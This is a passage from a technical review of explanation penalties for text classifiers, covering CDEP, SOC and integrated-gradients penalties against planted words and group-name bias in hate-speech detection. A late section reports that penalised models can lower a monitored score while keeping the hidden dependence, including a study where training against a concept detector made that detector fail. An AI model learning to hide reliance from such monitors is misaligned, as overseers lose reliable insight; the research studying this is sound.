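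In Boyle and colleagues' review, the hierarchical methods that show how phrases combine at each level, such as HEDGE and HE, come from work on smaller classifiers. The reviewed methods for large language models mostly group text to make long prompts manageable. MExGen leaves low-scoring paragraphs undivided, so it can miss an important phrase inside one. Kang and colleagues note that neither MExGen nor a similar coarse-to-fine method explicitly computes interactions. PartitionSHAP has a full hierarchy, but it divides a group's value among its members, so a phrase's score is still the sum of its words' scores. This work therefore includes little that corresponds to a full phrase tree for a large language model.

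The amount of computation is one obstacle. HEDGE evaluates 190 possible cuts in a 20-word sentence but 124,750 in a 500-word prompt. At 16 outputs per cut, searching the prompt would take about two million model runs. If each run required ten generated answers, as in CafGa, the search would require about 20 million answers.

A surrogate such as the one SPEX fits could let the search run with much less computation. Once fitted, it predicts the output for any set of words without running the model again, so HEDGE or HE could query it instead. Kang and colleagues didn't try this, and their accuracy figures don't show whether it would work. Their random masks keep about half of a text's words, while scoring a three-word phrase alone in a 500-word prompt means masking the other 497. The surrogate would therefore have to be accurate on inputs far from those used to fit it. The language model's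 response to a prompt with so few words left might also reveal little about how it processes the full one.

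## Correcting a classifier by penalising its phrase scores

If a tree shows that a hate-speech classifier treats the word "Muslim" as strong evidence of hate, a developer can try to correct the classifier by retraining it with a penalty on that word's score. This also tests the explanation method. If lowering the score changes how the classifier treats new texts containing the word, the score probably reflects something the classifier uses.

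### From a score to a penalty

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the correct labels. An explanation penalty adds a second term:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ (score − target)².

The sum is over words or phrases that a person has chosen, and the target is the score each one should have. The target is zero for a word that shouldn't matter by itself. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, a word that scores 3 and should score 0 adds 0.9 to the loss.

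The score has to be differentiable because training calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. CD, SOC and occlusion scores are all differentiable. A merge rule isn't, because a small change in the weights either leaves the tree unchanged or abruptly produces a different one. The penalties described here therefore use the scores without the tree.

The score also has to be quick to compute, because training recomputes it for every batch of texts. Penalties on gradient-based scores are slow because they require gradients of gradients. A penalty on CD scores needs only ordinary gradients, and a developer can save more time by freezing the network's early layers. Singh and colleagues describe the CD penalty as often orders of magnitude faster than gradient-based ones. However, the published timings for a small digit classifier, without frozen layers, don't show that advantage.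 One pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with the CD penalty, 11.2 and 17.8 seconds with two gradient-based penalties, and 4.7 seconds with no penalty.

### Planted words in film reviews

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, introduced this CD penalty as contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). Its loss is

Σᵢ (prediction loss for text i) + λ Σᵢ Σ_S ‖ β(xᵢ, S) − target(xᵢ, S) ‖₁,

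where β(xᵢ, S) contains the CD scores of the word group S in text i, after a softmax, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over the classes. The groups can be single words or phrases, so CDEP can also penalise combinations.

To test the method on text, the researchers planted misleading words in SST's training sentences, so that one word appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then tested an LSTM on sentences where the planted words carried no information about sentiment.

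| Planted words (positive / negative) | Training sentences affected | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| text / video | 100% | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| a / the | 27% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| she / he | 2% | 64.2% | 78.0% |

CDEP helped in all three cases, but the correction was probably incomplete, since other LSTMs reach 82 to 87% on SST-2. Rieger and colleagues don't report what their LSTM would score after training on clean data. In the pronoun test, they measured accuracy only on sentences containing "he" or "she". If these are as rare in the test set as in training, there are about 36 of them, and CDEP's improvement amounts to five more sentences classified correctly. They also didn't compare CDEP with the obvious alternative of deleting the planted words before training.

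In image experiments, CDEP made a skin-cancer classifier rely less on coloured patches found only in benign images. It also raised a digit classifier's accuracy from 0.2% to 31% on digits coloured differently than in training.

### Group names in hate speech

In real data, the misleading words are often names of groups. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a CNN to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. The CNN gave "I am gay" a 92% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 9%. When they penalised nonzero integrated-gradients scores for identity terms, both probabilities became 14%, and the F1 score on ordinary comments rose from 0.728 to 0.752. Replacing every identity term with the same token also removed the bias on artificial test sentences, but lowered F1 to 0.607.

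The penalty increased training time from 1 minute to 30, or to 6 with a rougher approximation of the scores. Liu and Avci also acknowledge that the classifier learns to disregard an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult. A word's integrated-gradients score includes a share of its interactions with other words, so pushing the score to zero in every text discourages the classifier from using those interactions.

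Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried to avoid this by penalising SOC scores, which average a word's effect over sampled contexts. They added α Σ φ(w)² to BERT's loss, where φ(w) is the SOC score of group name w and α plays the role of λ.

Suppose a group name raises the hate score by 2 in one context out of five and lowers it by 0.5 in the other four. Its average effect is zero, so an exact SOC score would bring no penalty, and the classifier could keep using the name in combination with its context. A penalty on plain occlusion squares the effect in each text separately, and averages (4 + 4 × 0.25)/5 = 1. In practice, Kennedy and colleagues drew only five samples per word to save time. The average of five random samples is rarely exactly zero, and the expected penalty is 0.2. SOC therefore still discourages the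 classifier from combining the name with its context, but only a fifth as strongly as occlusion does at the same α.

The researchers trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on 7,896 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They penalised the scores of 25 group names for Gab and 10 for Stormfront, chosen from the strongest features of a linear classifier. To measure false positives, they collected New York Times articles containing the same names (12,500 for Gab and 5,000 for Stormfront) and assumed none were hate speech.

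| Method | Gab: F1 | Gab: news articles flagged | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: news articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6% | 53.8 | 4.6% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

On Gab, the stronger SOC penalty cut false positives by more than half and lowered F1 by about one point, less than the variation between training runs. Deleting the names worked almost as well for the news articles but lowered F1 by 4.5 points, mainly because the classifier missed more hate speech. SOC's F1 was a few points higher than occlusion's on Gab and about one point higher on Stormfront. SOC took about 20 minutes per pass through the Gab data, compared with 13 for occlusion and 5 for ordinary training.

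The penalised classifier flagged far fewer news articles but more Gab posts. Its precision and recall for α = 1 imply that it flagged about 400 of the 1,586 Gab test posts, up from about 355, so a general drop in how often it predicts hate speech cannot explain the change on news.

A replication using the original code, *Reproducibility Report* (Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick, 2021), had less success. The SOC penalty lowered false positives for the Gab model only from 29.5% to 25.4%, while the occlusion penalty lowered them to 9.8%. Both runs used α = 0.1, the setting at which SOC also trailed occlusion in the original study, so this result doesn't directly contradict the original. The Stormfront result is more troubling, because false positives rose from 8.1% to 9.1% with α = 1. Purohit and colleagues nevertheless list the Stormfront improvement among the claims they reproduced.

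### What an improvement proves about the score

Unlike AOPC, these experiments test a score by changing the classifier and then running it on complete texts, so the classifier's response to text with gaps can't distort the result. If lowering the score of "Muslim" makes the classifier stop flagging neutral articles about Muslims, the score must be connected to whatever caused the false positives.

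A score can work well as a penalty even if it is inaccurate as an explanation. With a target of zero, the squared penalty is the same for a score of +3 and a score of −3, so the score only needs to be large in magnitude when the classifier depends on a word and small when it doesn't. Occlusion can give "good" the wrong sign in "not good", yet it still worked well as a penalty. The text experiments targeted individual words, so they did not test phrase scores or interactions.

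A more general improvement in accuracy proves even less, because a penalty may help for unrelated reasons. Penalising the scores of randomly chosen words would be a useful control, but neither CDEP's text experiment nor the Gab study included one. *ER-Test* (2022) notes that most research on such penalties had tested classifiers on data like their training data, with only small tests on other kinds of text. It proposes testing on unseen datasets, slightly edited texts and sentences written to check particular abilities.

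Researchers can also measure a classifier's reliance on a word without using explanations. *UNMASK* (2026) does this with texts that contain a cue but whose correct label contradicts it, such as a negative review containing a word typical of positive ones. If the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often on these texts than on texts without the cue, it probably relies on the cue. Kennedy and colleagues' news test uses the same idea, but has no comparison set of articles without group names.

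Penalising explanation scores is also not necessarily the best way to correct a classifier. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) compared this with training a model to give stable predictions when irrelevant features change. All but one of these robustness methods matched or beat the explanation penalties on every benchmark, and on two real-world datasets they improved accuracy by 3 to 10% on the group where it was lowest.

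### When the score falls but the dependence remains

A network penalised for a word's score may be able to reduce that score without ignoring the word. This is a particular risk with CD, because a word's own score leaves out its interactions. In the earlier LSTM example, "not" scored close to zero even though it closed the gate for "good". A planted word could likewise lower the positive score by closing the gates for words of praise, and a penalty on the planted word's own score would barely discourage this. This might explain why CDEP's correction was incomplete, though nobody has checked. Penalising the planted word's combinations with other words would prevent the problem, but would take more computation.

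Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found this kind of failure in a transformer trained on SST-2. They penalised the network when its top-layer attention differed from the words that a heuristic marked as the reasons for each label. The score for agreement with those words rose from 35.6 to 78.6 for top-layer attention, but hardly changed for two other ways of scoring words in the same network (50.7 to 50.6 and 58.5 to 58.4). Training had changed the top layer, while the layers below still used much the same words. Even so, the network's average F1 on a different set of film reviews rose from 91.0 to 93.1. Someone who looked only at the penalised score and the F1 would have wrongly concluded that the network now relied on the right words.

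Scores that depend on the whole network were harder to satisfy this way. When Ferreira and colleagues forced a close match for a score that combines attention from all layers, the other scores moved too, but F1 on SST-2 fell from 94.4 to 91.1. SOC and occlusion also depend on the whole network, since they measure changes in its final output. But the network could still get around a penalty on them by learning to treat the padding token like the group name. Replacing the name with padding would then leave the output unchanged, even if replacing it with an ordinary word would not.

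In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) worked with much larger models, and penalised how much the output depends on an internal concept rather than on a word. In language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, without harming general abilities. In some experiments, the detector used in training no longer found the concept reliably afterwards, but a newly fitted one usually did. The original detector remained largely reliable when training did not pass gradients through its score. CDEP and Kennedy and colleagues' method can't avoid passing gradients through the score, because that is how they change the classifier.

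The most direct evidence on hate speech comes from *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) and is fairly reassuring. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues penalised the scores of words for race, gender and religion in several language models, which reduced several kinds of bias with little or no loss of accuracy in most cases. They then took BERT models trained to reduce racial bias and checked whether explanations could still identify the remaining biased predictions. To measure bias independently, they replaced one group's name with another's and recorded the change in the predicted probability.

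Occlusion scores and most gradient scores that ignore sign still identified these predictions after the penalty. Attention scores became much worse at identifying them, especially when attention was the penalised score. This fits with Ferreira and colleagues' results and suggests that the choice of score determines how easily the dependence can go undetected.

Wang and colleagues also tried using average scores to pick the least biased of several finished models. No explanation method did this as consistently as swapping the group names in a validation set and measuring the change directly.
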